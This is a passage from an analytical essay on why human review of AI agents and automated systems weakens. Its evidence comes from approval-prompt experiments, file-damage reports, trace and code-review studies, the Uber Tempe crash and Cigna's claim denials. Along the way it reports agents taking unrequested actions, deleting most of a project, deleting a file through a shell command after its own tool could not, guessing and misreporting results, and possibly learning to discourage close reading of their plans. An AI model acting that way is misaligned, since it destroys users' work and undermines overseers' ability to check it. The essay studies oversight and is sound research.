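| Approval rate for those prompts | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Overreaching actions blocked, by any route | 60% | 54% | 40% |

The people who had set their own rules saw fewer prompts than the first group but approved more of the overreaching actions. They chose "ask first" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they were still prompted for most decisions. After adjustment for the particular actions and their order, they blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the first group (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). The gap with the second group was about 15 points but was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

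Yan preregistered the comparison of how much each group blocked, but the comparison of approval rates was exploratory. The participants' own rules also explain a small part of the gap in approval rates. People who chose "never" for a category saw no prompts about it, so the third group's approval rate leaves out some of the actions its members were most likely to refuse. Counting every overreaching action, including those that the rules allowed or blocked automatically, 60% went ahead in the third group, compared with 40% in the first.

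Yan's totals work out to about 9 seconds per prompt for the third group and 8 seconds for the first, so rushing does not explain why the third group approved more. Perhaps setting the rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the risks, but the experiment did not test this. The second group's result suggests that better-targeted prompts may not produce stricter decisions. Seven of their ten prompts deserved refusal by Yan's standard, yet they approved these at about the same rate as people who saw all 18 actions.

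Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Calling the airport to confirm a flight counted as overreach because nobody had asked for it, but 88% of the first group and everyone in the third group who saw the prompt allowed it. Without the airport call, the two groups' approval rates are 32% and 61%. Other approvals contradicted the answers participants had given about similar actions before the simulation. In the third group, 56 prompts were for actions of a kind the participant had said the assistant should never take, and participants approved 24 of them.

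Yan worked alone, and the results need to be replicated. The sessions took about 11 minutes, nobody's money or data was at risk, and a simulated day is too short to show how people behave after weeks of prompts. Yan also recruited extra participants for the third group after random assignment had ended. The original random sample had only 16 people in that group, and the difference in blocking in that sample was slightly larger, at 25 points.

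The first group approved 94% of the necessary actions and 40% of the overreaching ones. If only 5% of the prompts had been for overreaching actions and the group had made the same choices, its overall approval rate would have been about 91%. A rate close to Anthropic's 93% for Claude Code users could therefore come from people who stop 60% of overreaching actions.

### From approving to monitoring

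Many experienced users avoid approval prompts. In February 2026, Anthropic compared Claude Code users with different amounts of experience, as described in CFA UK's repost of *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*. New users let the agent run with full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work an agent does between receiving a message and stopping.

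People may grow careless and turn off prompts they have stopped reading, or they may deliberately switch from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when something looks wrong. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* takes the second view, noting that experienced users interrupt more during complex tasks.

The rise in interruptions gives the second view some support. Auto-approval could explain part of the rise, because users who have turned off the prompts can no longer stop the agent by refusing one and have to interrupt it instead. But if this explained the whole rise, and sessions with and without auto-approval had the same number of turns, users would have to interrupt about 21% of turns in auto-approved sessions and only 1% in the others to produce the overall rates. The real difference is probably smaller, so experienced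 users probably interrupt more for other reasons too. They may be better at spotting problems, or they may give the agent longer tasks with more chances to go wrong.

However, an interruption rate, like an approval rate, does not show whether people intervened in the turns that needed it, and they left about 91% of turns uninterrupted. The most experienced users may also have been more comfortable with auto-approval from the start, since people who disliked working this way may have stopped using the product. Anthropic adds, in The Greek Courier's copy of the study, *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice*, that manual approval was the default at the time, so part of the change may just be users adjusting the settings to suit themselves.

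Reviewers who deliberately switch to monitoring an agent instead of approving each action take on a different task. The longest uninterrupted stretches of work in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months, which is long enough for the vigilance decrement to matter. A reviewer who is monitoring may also notice a destructive command too late to stop it.

Practitioners' accounts support both interpretations. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners in the summer of 2026, then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 20.6% said they approved requests by default. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests. Another said a three-hour deadline left no time to read anything.

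But many respondents said they were selective. Roughly three-quarters checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 64% did so when a request was unexpected. Half set limits before the agent started, for example by blocking certain folders, and 69% interrupted or redirected it. But 40% said they sometimes let it run with little monitoring. Respondents could choose several answers, so the same person may do all of these at different times.

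Reading only the risky-looking requests saves effort, but it can miss a dangerous request that looks routine, such as `python3 setup.py`. The respondents were also volunteers describing their own behavior, and few people like to admit that they approve things unread. Salerno and colleagues conclude that software should not treat repeated approval as proof of what a user wants, because it may only reflect fatigue or a deadline.

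### When agents damage files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyzes 290 public reports of agents misusing access to files, posted between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, and the rest describe attacks that someone demonstrated or flaws that had not yet caused damage. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the reported cases. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt did not explain what the command would do. A few cases involved both.

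One Cursor user turned off deletion protection so that the agent could remove some duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Approving all future `sed -i` commands is similar, because in both cases the user relaxes a rule for one reasonable task and it stays relaxed for everything that follows.

The 80 reports show that auto-approval can lead to serious damage, but not how much it raises the risk. They make up 28% of the total. If people use auto-approval in 20% to 40% of sessions, as Claude Code users did in Anthropic's study, about that share of reports would involve it even if it made no difference. The comparison is rough because the reports cover 13 agents and many may not mention the user's settings. People are also more likely to post about a large loss than a small one.

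The reports do show why it matters whether a person checks an action before or after it happens. Among reports that made clear whether the user had noticed the harm, 83% of users noticed it immediately. Yet in 40% of cases with a known outcome, at least some of the data was permanently lost, and another 29% took substantial effort to repair. A person who spots every mistake immediately can still lose files they would have saved by refusing the agent's request for approval.

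The model's own mistakes contributed to 168 reports, and weaknesses in the surrounding software contributed to 218, more than user review did. For example, an agent that could not delete a file with its built-in tool could sometimes delete it with a shell command. More careful review would not have prevented damage from actions that never triggered a prompt.

### Checking what an agent did

When an agent has finished, the user can read its trace, a record of the steps it took and its reasons for them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people find errors this way. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that browses the web.

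In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once, one of which was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Of 12 completed attempts, 10 were wrong. In six of them, the agent could not find the youth price and guessed it. Three of those six participants noticed the guess, but none of the three reached the right answer. Another participant read in the trace that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart and believed it, although the cart contained only two.

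The second study compared three ways to summarize a trace. A flowchart showed the main steps, a short text linked its claims to screenshots, and a checklist showed which task requirements the agent had met and what it had assumed. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the text and 65% with the checklist. Each design came with different tasks, so the differences may partly reflect task difficulty. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A flowchart can encourage this mistake because it can show a sensible plan without showing that the agent carried out a step badly.

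For the third study, the researchers built a new interface around the checklist and tested it against a version of the original. With each interface, participants judged four answers, two of them wrong. They judged correctly 73% of the time with the original and 77% with the new one, a difference of two decisions out of 48.

The study's averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with both interfaces, so the new design did not help them catch more errors. The slight gain in accuracy came entirely from rejecting fewer correct answers. Participants who found an error took about 230 seconds on average with the new interface, down from 271. But those who missed an error were more confident with the new interface, rating their confidence 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6. Twelve participants are too few to rule out a real improvement in accuracy, and the change in confidence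 is uncertain too.

Participants missed nearly half of the errors, even though they knew that their job was to judge the answers and spent about four minutes on each. Half of the answers were wrong, so rare errors cannot explain these misses, and neither can a long series of prompts. Even a reviewer who pays full attention may therefore have too little sensitivity to catch an agent's mistakes, and a reviewer at work would probably spend less time on each answer.

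### Code review after an order to double output

Developers usually submit finished code as a pull request, a proposal to change a project's shared code. A colleague traditionally reviews the request before anyone merges it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) studied 802 developers at a company that had told its staff to double their output with AI.

The share of pull requests that received at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The company kept up with the extra code by letting more of it skip human review rather than through faster reviewing.

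He and colleagues also estimate that pull requests per developer rose by a factor of 1.8 after the order.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 180 |
| With a human review | 89 | about 122 |
| Without a human review | 11 | about 58 |

The figures may not cover exactly the same months, so the table is approximate. But it suggests that people reviewed more pull requests than before, and that the number nobody reviewed grew about fivefold.

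The share of pull requests that developers merged hardly changed. Pull requests written with AI were as likely to be merged as others, although they were larger (a median of 66 changed lines compared with 41). This shows that the extra code reached the product instead of piling up in a queue. As He and colleagues point out, the merge rate is a weak indicator of quality because it depends on how strict the review is. If reviewers become more lenient while the code gets worse, the merge rate can stay the same.

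Reverts are a slightly better test because someone has to decide to undo a merged change. Reverts per developer rose by a factor of 1.4, but pull requests rose more, so reverts per pull request fell by about 22%. The new process evidently did not cause a surge in obvious failures. But somebody has to notice a fault before reverting the change, and fewer people were reading the code. Developers can also fix a bug with a new change instead of undoing the old one, and some security flaws stay hidden for years. A better test would be to plant known errors, or to have experts review a random sample of merged code without knowing whether a person had reviewed it.

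The remaining human reviews don't seem to have become careless. After the order, pull requests written with AI received about 9% more human comments than others and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review. Review declined at this company mainly because of a decision about which code people would see.

Evidence from other projects is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analyzes public code from 224 organizations and finds that people reviewed a smaller share of AI pull requests than of others, with a median gap of about 8 percentage points. The gap disappears when each contributor's work is weighted separately, so a few prolific contributors may account for it. Contributors who seemed to run fleets of agents got the least review. In the full data, the share of their pull requests that another person reviewed fell below 30%.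 But that share was only about 50% in early 2024, before they were using such tools, so a large part of the difference came from the contributors themselves rather than the tools.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that in open-source projects, most pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without any explicit review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds that pull requests from four of the five agents it examined received more comments than those written by people, even though developers merged them faster. The additional comments could reflect closer reading or more problems to discuss. Neither study measured how many errors reviewers caught.

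### The argument that oversight wears people down

Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument about lost skills to AI agents, and summarize their claim as "oversight degrades the overseer". They add that users have to pursue their own goals while judging whether each of the agent's steps is safe, and that the agent produces text faster than anyone can read it.

Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop, though they do not show that it has happened. If developers train agents to win approval, and tired users approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, the agents may learn to produce plans that discourage close reading. Yan's participants approved many actions of kinds they had earlier said they never wanted, which supports the concern that approval is a poor guide to what people want.

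Much of the evidence in their position paper comes from other kinds of work. For example, they cite a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but writing an essay is very different from supervising an agent. To test their central claim, researchers would need to follow the same people through months of using agents and regularly measure how many known errors they caught.

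Mitchell and colleagues reply to three objections, the first of which is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine gives people results to judge, while an agent takes actions that people have to authorize, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to keep up. The practitioners who read risky requests more carefully have arguably begun to adapt, though nobody has measured whether this helps them catch more errors.

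Mitchell and colleagues also reject a second objection, that better explanations and records will solve the problem. They agree that these would help, but argue that tired people read explanations superficially and may trust a system more just because it offers them. They add that no interface can relieve someone whose employer gives them too much to review. The trace studies partly support their argument, because a clearer display made people more confident without helping them catch more wrong answers.

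The third objection is that people won't need to supervise agents once the agents reliably do what users want. Mitchell and colleagues answer that no one has demonstrated such reliability, and that agents flexible enough to serve people with conflicting needs will always fail sometimes. But the objection holds even for imperfect agents if their failures are so rare and mild that checking every action isn't worth the effort. The reply is much stronger for actions such as deleting a company's only copy of its data, where a single failure could outweigh years of saved effort.

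## Whether review stops working before it is formally removed

An organization may stop asking people to check a system once the remaining errors no longer justify the effort. But long before that decision, the reviewers' detection rate may have fallen to a negligible level as the system became more reliable, while the organization's procedures still counted their review as a safeguard.

To show that review stopped working before it was formally removed, we need evidence that reviewers once caught a useful share of errors and that this share fell because the system improved. Finding that reviewers are careless is not enough on its own.

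### What would confirm the claim

The most direct test would follow the same reviewers for months as the system's error rate fell, regularly measuring how many errors of similar difficulty they caught. A second group would review a system with a constant error rate, because boredom or a growing workload might also reduce detection. No published study appears to have done this. Anthropic's test of permission prompts measured changes within a session, and the flight simulations lasted a few hours at most. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) acknowledges that nearly all its evidence on oversight predates agents that can work alone for long periods.

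The study would be hard to run. Even a rough estimate of the detection rate, such as 30% give or take 13 percentage points, would require about 50 natural errors per measurement. To find that many, researchers would need about 500 items at an error rate of 10%, but 50,000 at 0.1%. One person reviewing 200 items a day would take 250 working days to review 50,000, and the researchers would also need an independent way to find the errors that person missed. Planting errors would shorten the study, but it would also make errors more common, and the study is partly meant to test the effect of their rarity.

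*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tests one step of the argument, that overestimating a system's reliability reduces checking, with an AI model as the reviewer instead of a person. When the model was told that the error rate was 3%, but it was really 30%, it looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews. When it was told the true rate, it looked something up in all 40. The instructions spelled out what checking would cost, so the result shows how this reduction can happen, not how much less people actually check.

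Detection can also be low from the start. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They were confident but missed defects that caused no visible failure, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a particular fault. A company that measures its reviewers for the first time and gets a poor result therefore cannot tell whether they have become worse.

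### Errors caught and errors missed

The table shows what the claim would mean for 1,000 items. The error rates and detection rates are made up.

| Error rate *p* | Detection rate *h* | Errors | Caught | Missed | Missed if nobody reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 100 | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| 1% | 30% | 10 | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1 |

Review has lost nearly all its effect by the last row. Removing the reviewer there would increase missed errors by only about 5%, whereas in the first row it would multiply them by five. If the reviewer still spent a minute on each item, each catch would take 12.5 minutes of work in the first row and about 333 hours in the last.

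Yet missed errors fall from 20 to about 1. Even though the reviewer in the last row catches almost nothing, people who depend on the system are better off there unless the remaining errors are on average more than about 21 times as harmful as the earlier ones.

If the reviewer had kept catching 80% of errors, misses would have fallen to 2 in the second row and 0.2 in the third. The decline in detection therefore adds 5 missed errors per 1,000 items when the error rate is 1%, but only 0.75 when it is 0.1%. In this example, the decline adds the most missed errors partway through the system's improvement, when the system seems good enough to trust but still makes a fair number of mistakes.

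Rare disasters can become more common even when reviewers miss fewer errors overall. Suppose that one action in 100,000 would destroy a company's data, and that engineers have reduced many ordinary mistakes but not this one. If detection of these actions also falls from 80% to 5%, the number that get through rises from 0.2 to 0.95 per 100,000 actions. Disasters become almost five times as common, even though missed errors of all kinds have fallen by about 95%. The increase would be smaller if reviewers still noticed obviously dangerous actions.

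The table also holds the amount of work constant. Naito (2026) argues in *Flow-by-Flow* that in fields where errors can do severe harm, the total number of failures matters more than the rate, and that failures increase if volume grows faster than the error rate falls. Volume would have to grow about 21-fold to cancel the improvement between the table's first and last rows. An organization that went from 1,000 items a week in the first row to 25,000 in the last would miss about 24 errors a week instead of 20.

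### Why fewer catches can mislead

Organizations rarely have figures like these, because they usually count the errors reviewers catch but not the ones they miss. The number of catches depends on *p* × *h*, so very different values of *p* and *h* can produce the same count. Each row below gives three catches per 1,000 items.

| Error rate *p* | Detection rate *h* | Caught per 1,000 | Missed per 1,000 |
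|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 100% | 3 | 0 |
| 0.375% | 80% | 3 | 0.75 |
| 1% | 30% | 3 | 7 |
| 10% | 3% | 3 | 97 |

Reviewers may catch fewer errors because the system makes fewer, because they miss more, or both. A manager who sees catches fall from 80 to 3 may conclude that the system has become about 27 times more reliable. If the share of errors that reviewers catch has also fallen, from 80% to 30%, the real improvement is tenfold. If reviewers have almost stopped reading, the system may not have improved.

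A manager who mistakenly thinks that review is hardly needed may give each reviewer more items. Reviewers then have less time for each item and catch even fewer errors, which can reinforce the manager's mistake. Naito makes the underlying point that institutions respond only to the errors they detect.

A second person who checks the same items independently can help separate the reviewer's detection rate from the system's error rate. Suppose that in 10,000 items the first reviewer catches 30 errors and the second catches 50, including 15 that the first also caught. That suggests the first reviewer detects 30% of errors (15 of 50), so their 30 catches imply about 100 errors in total. The estimated detection rate is too high if both reviewers tend to miss the same difficult errors.

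Activity figures are even less informative than catches. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* gives the example of the payments company Stripe, whose agents reportedly produce more than 1,300 pull requests a week that still go through human review. That number doesn't show how closely people read the code, how many defects they missed, or whether a reviewer ever changed the outcome.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) suggests comparing how often reviewers override a system with its measured error rate. By its standard, a reviewer who never overrides a system known to make errors isn't reviewing. That standard is too strict for small samples. At an error rate of 0.1%, a perfect reviewer has a 37% chance of finding nothing to override in 1,000 items, and a 5% chance in 3,000.

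The same calculation shows how much evidence an organization needs before it removes review. *Counting the Bandages* recommends about 3/*q* audits without an error, where *q* is the error rate below which skipping review would be acceptable. If the true rate were *q* or higher, a run of clean audits that long would happen at most about 5% of the time. For a *q* of 0.1%, that means 3,000 audits. In the paper's experiment, the AI made no natural errors in 140 briefs, which rules out only error rates above about 2%.

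This rule assumes that auditors catch every error. If they catch 30%, the organization needs about 10,000 clean audits, and if they catch 5%, it needs about 60,000. Months of approvals from a reviewer who has stopped paying attention are therefore very weak evidence that the system is safe without a reviewer.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over if the car failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, explained the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

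The car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of her, and its software could not predict that someone might cross away from a crosswalk. It detected an imminent collision with 1.2 seconds left. Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second after such a detection, to guard against false alarms and give the operator time to take over. But the operator had spent about five of the last six seconds looking down towards her phone, which streamed a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

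Review was clearly nominal on that trip, because Uber's plan for emergencies depended on an operator who wasn't watching. It is much less clear that the car's reliability caused her inattention. The NTSB calls her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency and says that operators are more likely to become complacent when an automated system is better. She had completed the same route 73 times with the car driving itself, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. She could have learned from many uneventful trips that looking away was safe.

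The NTSB did not compare the operator's attention on this trip with her attention when she started the job, so its investigation can't show a decline. The car was a prototype that Uber expected to make mistakes, and operators said they met people crossing away from crosswalks. The vigilance decrement is a poor explanation because the show was already playing when the trip began. The NTSB also ruled out fatigue.

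The evidence about staffing and supervision is stronger. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators from two to one per car, which let it run more cars. The NTSB concluded that this removed a backup and gave the remaining operator more to do, since she now had to record unusual events on a tablet as well as watch the road. She was not using the tablet just before the crash, so that task did not directly cause her to look away. A colleague in the next seat might still have noticed the pedestrian, or discouraged her from watching a show.

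Uber could also check whether operators were paying attention, because each car had a camera facing the driver. Supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they identified 18 operators who had broken the ban on using phones. Uber therefore had some evidence that operators were not always watching, but it kept relying on them as though they were. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked this operator's recordings, and she had received an award for her performance in late 2017.

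### Claims denied in 1.2 seconds

Review of some insurance claims at Cigna, a large US health insurer, seems to have been nominal from the start. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours in total, compared with 25,000 hours if they had spent five minutes on each claim.

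Cigna called the system PXDX, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". It checked whether the patient's diagnosis was on Cigna's list of acceptable conditions for the test or treatment. If not, the system marked the claim for denial and sent it to a company doctor. Former employees said the doctors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

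Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds, so the doctor's signature mattered. One denied claim was for a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. The test confirmed the deficiency, and an independent doctor later decided that the test had been medically necessary, but the patient had to pursue his appeal for seven months after the test.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews did not deny anyone care because they took place after treatment. It also called the description of doctors denying claims without examining them "incorrect", but declined to elaborate.

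If the former employees are right, the process never required doctors to check the system's denials, so the lack of review did not come from doctors gradually learning to trust a system that was usually right. Alan Muney, who helped create the system, said that no doctor or nurse reviewed PXDX denials, and that manual review would have meant hiring many more doctors. Cigna had been paying some claims because checking them cost too much, and the list let it deny them. For one nerve test, Cigna expected to deny more than 17,800 additional claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per claim.

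Time pressure may have made matters worse. Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how many PXDX cases each had handled. But even with unlimited time, a doctor who didn't open the file would have had too little information to judge whether a test was necessary.

Appeals were unlikely to reveal many of the mistakes. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PXDX denial, so a low number of successful appeals would be weak evidence about the other 95%. ProPublica later reported that a congressional committee had asked Cigna for documents about the system. The committee's chair noted that members of Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans appealed about one in five refusals to authorize a procedure and won about 80% of those appeals. About 16% of all such refusals were therefore overturned. But those refusals came from a different process, and people probably appeal when they have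 a strong case, so the figure is not an estimate of how often PXDX was wrong.

### Too much work for the reviewers

Time pressure can weaken review even if the quality of the work being reviewed stays the same. Naito cites evidence from patent offices, where some promotions reduce the hours an examiner gets for each application. After these promotions, examiners searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. Greater trust in an automated system cannot explain that change.

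Naito argues that AI could put many institutions in this position because it lets people submit more work than reviewers can read. In December 2025, Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times the previous month's total, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting.

In his model, reviewing *V* submissions properly takes *V* × *L* hours, where *L* is the time each one needs, and reviewers have *C* hours available. If *V* × *L* stays above *C*, they have to skip some submissions or read them all less carefully, and review eventually becomes nominal. Suppose a team has just enough time to review everything it receives today, and the load grows by 30% a year. After five years, it can properly review only about 27% of the load. Doubling the number of reviewers postpones the shortage by only 2.6 years.

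The model is a hypothesis that Naito has not fitted to data. It is meant for fields such as patents and court filings, where anyone can submit work, and he notes that a hospital whose staff review a fixed caseload may be able to keep up. But the model suggests a second explanation whenever detection falls as AI improves. Better AI usually encourages people to produce more with it, so reviewers may miss more because they are busier, not because they trust the system more. To confirm the original claim, a study would therefore have to keep the reviewers' workload constant.

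### What the law asks of reviewers

The main legal duty of human oversight in Europe comes from Article 14 of the EU AI Act. It requires companies to design high-risk AI systems, such as those used to select job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name.

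These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027, for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*).

Article 14 of the EU AI Act names automation bias, but awareness is a weak remedy for it. In the research that Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed, neither training nor instructions prevented the bias. Article 14 also sets no minimum detection rate, so a company could teach its reviewers about the bias and give them a stop button without measuring how many errors they catch. Because the Act requires oversight to be effective, regulators could still ask for evidence that it works.

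European data protection law already restricts important decisions made by machines alone. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion piece from July 2026, points out that organizations cannot avoid this restriction with a token review. The reviewer needs the authority to overrule the decision and the knowledge to weigh the relevant information. The article argues that a law can guarantee reviewers the chance to intervene, but not the ability to recognize when they should.

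In 2022, Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms, and argued that the evidence does not show that people can do what these policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies can do harm by making flawed algorithms seem acceptable. An agency can answer objections to an algorithm by pointing to the person who makes the final decision, and can blame that person when something goes wrong.

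The Cigna case resembles this, although it involved a company and a simple matching rule. A doctor's signature made each denial look like a medical judgment, but California already required a "thorough, fair and objective investigation" of claims. Maryland's regulator said that doctors who only approved the software's output would find it difficult to comply with state law. The rules were demanding enough, but the system ran for more than a decade without regulators stopping it.

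Green proposed that agencies should have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that the planned form of oversight works, before the public decides whether to allow it. But a test before adoption would measure reviewers who are new to the system and probably alert. If reviewers catch fewer errors as they gain experience, the agency would have to repeat the test for as long as it counted them as a safeguard.

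### Control without approving every action

Some people who accept that constant review fails are fairly optimistic about the alternatives. The 2026 Singapore Consensus says that people cannot approve every action in the long, complex sequences that agents carry out. It recommends saving human decisions for actions that are risky or hard to reverse, and relaxing the requirements as an agent proves reliable.

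Removing prompts for actions the system handles reliably would give reviewers a better reason to read the rest. But organizations would need better evidence of reliability than a high approval rate, because reviewers may be approving prompts without reading them.

How much human review a system needs can depend as much on choosing the right cases for people to review as on the system's accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

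Formally ending weak review can also be an improvement, as Anthropic argued when it replaced permission prompts that users mostly accepted. An organization that knows it has no effective reviewer has more reason to look for other protection. It could also have the reviewer examine a small sample of cases thoroughly. That would not stop errors outside the sample, but it would show how common they were.

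In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more general case for forms of control that don't require a person to check each action. They expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did, and controlling it to make up a growing share of human work. They point to methods from other areas of engineering, including audits, monitoring, circuit breakers that halt a system when something abnormal happens, and limits that give a system only the access its task requires.

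These methods depend on human attention to different degrees. Monitoring can produce alarms, most of which will be false when faults are rare. The quality of an audit depends on the auditor. A limit on access works even if nobody is watching, as long as nobody has relaxed it for an earlier task and forgotten to restore it. For example, an agent without access to a company's live database cannot delete it, even if a developer approves its commands carelessly.

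Volvo had equipped the car in Tempe with a safeguard of this kind, automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians. Uber disabled it whenever its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the car had no way to prioritize conflicting brake commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its braking system on and no response from the driver, using 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to less than 10 mph before impact in the other three. These were the manufacturer's own simulations, but when Thatcham Research, a British testing organization, recreated the crash on a closed course, the same model of car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly. After the crash, Uber worked with Volvo to resolve the conflicts between the systems and left Volvo's braking on when it resumed testing.

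## What keeps reviewers effective, and how well it works

Automatic braking can protect a pedestrian even if nobody is watching the road. Many errors have no such safeguard, so organizations also look for ways to keep reviewers effective. The right remedy depends on why reviewers miss errors.

### Making rare errors more common

Airports try to counteract the rarity of real threats with threat image projection (TIP), which adds an X-ray image of a fictitious gun, knife or bomb to the scan of a real passenger's bag. They typically do this to 1% to 4% of bags (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*). A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it had added one. If it had, the screener checks the bag again without the fictitious item; otherwise, staff inspect the bag. A screener who doesn't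 respond in time sees a message about the missed image (Hofer and Schwaninger, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, 2005).

In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues tested a similar idea in the laboratory by asking people to search simulated bags for guns and knives, which rarely appeared. In the middle of the task, they inserted a burst of bags, half of which contained a weapon, and told participants after each one whether they had been right. The burst reduced the prevalence effect in the ordinary bags, for which participants got no feedback.

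Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, with 102 students who looked for a letter T among Ls. Each student searched 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T, and another 250 with 50 extra displays added. The extra displays either came in a burst, with a T in half of the displays, or were scattered through the task, with a T in every one. Both versions clearly improved detection of the rare Ts in the ordinary displays, and false alarms stayed around 2% or lower. Students took about 3.0 seconds to decide that there was no T, up from 2.8, and had a fifth more displays to search.

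The benefit depended on how closely the extra targets matched the real ones. When students searched for both T and O, extra displays helped most with whichever letter appeared in them more often. Eye tracking suggested that people looked more readily at items resembling that letter, rather than inspecting more of the display. A company that planted only file deletions among an agent's commands might therefore do little to help reviewers notice a leaked password.

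Airports also add targets much less often. The scattered displays raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%, while the airport that Buser and colleagues studied added threats to 2.9% of bags. In the laboratory, people still miss many targets when targets are that rare.

Several other attempts to make people search more thoroughly have failed. *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful* reports six experiments on showing people where they had looked. Only one found a benefit, which disappeared when the researchers repeated that experiment. Becker and colleagues list other disappointing remedies, including a forced delay before answering and splitting each display into two halves. False feedback has worked better, though an employer who used it would have to lie to staff about their performance. Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment by Schwark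 and colleagues in which people became more willing to report targets after the experimenters falsely told them they had missed some.

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment with 290 users of DiagnosUs, an app on which people compete for small prizes by labeling medical images. The users judged whether white blood cells were blasts, a cancerous type. They received feedback on a third of the images, and the researchers set the share of blasts in that third to either 20% or 50%. Among the images without feedback, the share was 20% in both conditions.

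When blasts made up 20% of the feedback images, users missed roughly 35% to 40% of the blasts in the images without feedback and wrongly flagged 10% to 15% of the normal cells. When blasts made up 50%, users missed fewer blasts but flagged more normal cells, which brought the two error rates much closer together. This suggests that users had become more willing to call a cell a blast, which is useful only where a miss is worse than a false alarm.

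Balancing the feedback between blasts and normal cells also raised the share of blasts among all the images from 20% to 30%. Prizes depended only on the feedback images, so balancing them gave users a good reason to report blasts more readily. An employer could change the feedback, the share of blasts and the incentive together, so this matters more for explaining the result than for using it. A bigger limitation is that 20% is far above the error rate of a reliable system, and the users were labeling cells without any AI recommendation to check.

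Epping and colleagues also tried correcting the answers afterwards. They asked some users for the probability that each cell was a blast and adjusted each user's probabilities using the images with known answers. They then averaged nine users' adjusted probabilities and adjusted the average. This cut the share of missed blasts to about 9%, with false alarms around 3%, even when only 20% of the feedback images showed blasts. Pooling nine yes-or-no answers without correction missed 28% of blasts.

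Adding reviewers can lead to more missed errors if they share the same bias. In an earlier experiment that Epping and colleagues reanalyzed, individuals missed 51% of blasts when only 10% of cells were blasts, and a majority vote of seven people missed more. If each of three independent reviewers misses 60% of errors, a majority vote misses about 65%. Acting on any single reviewer's objection would cut that to about 22% but cause more false alarms.

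### Measuring reviewers with seeded errors

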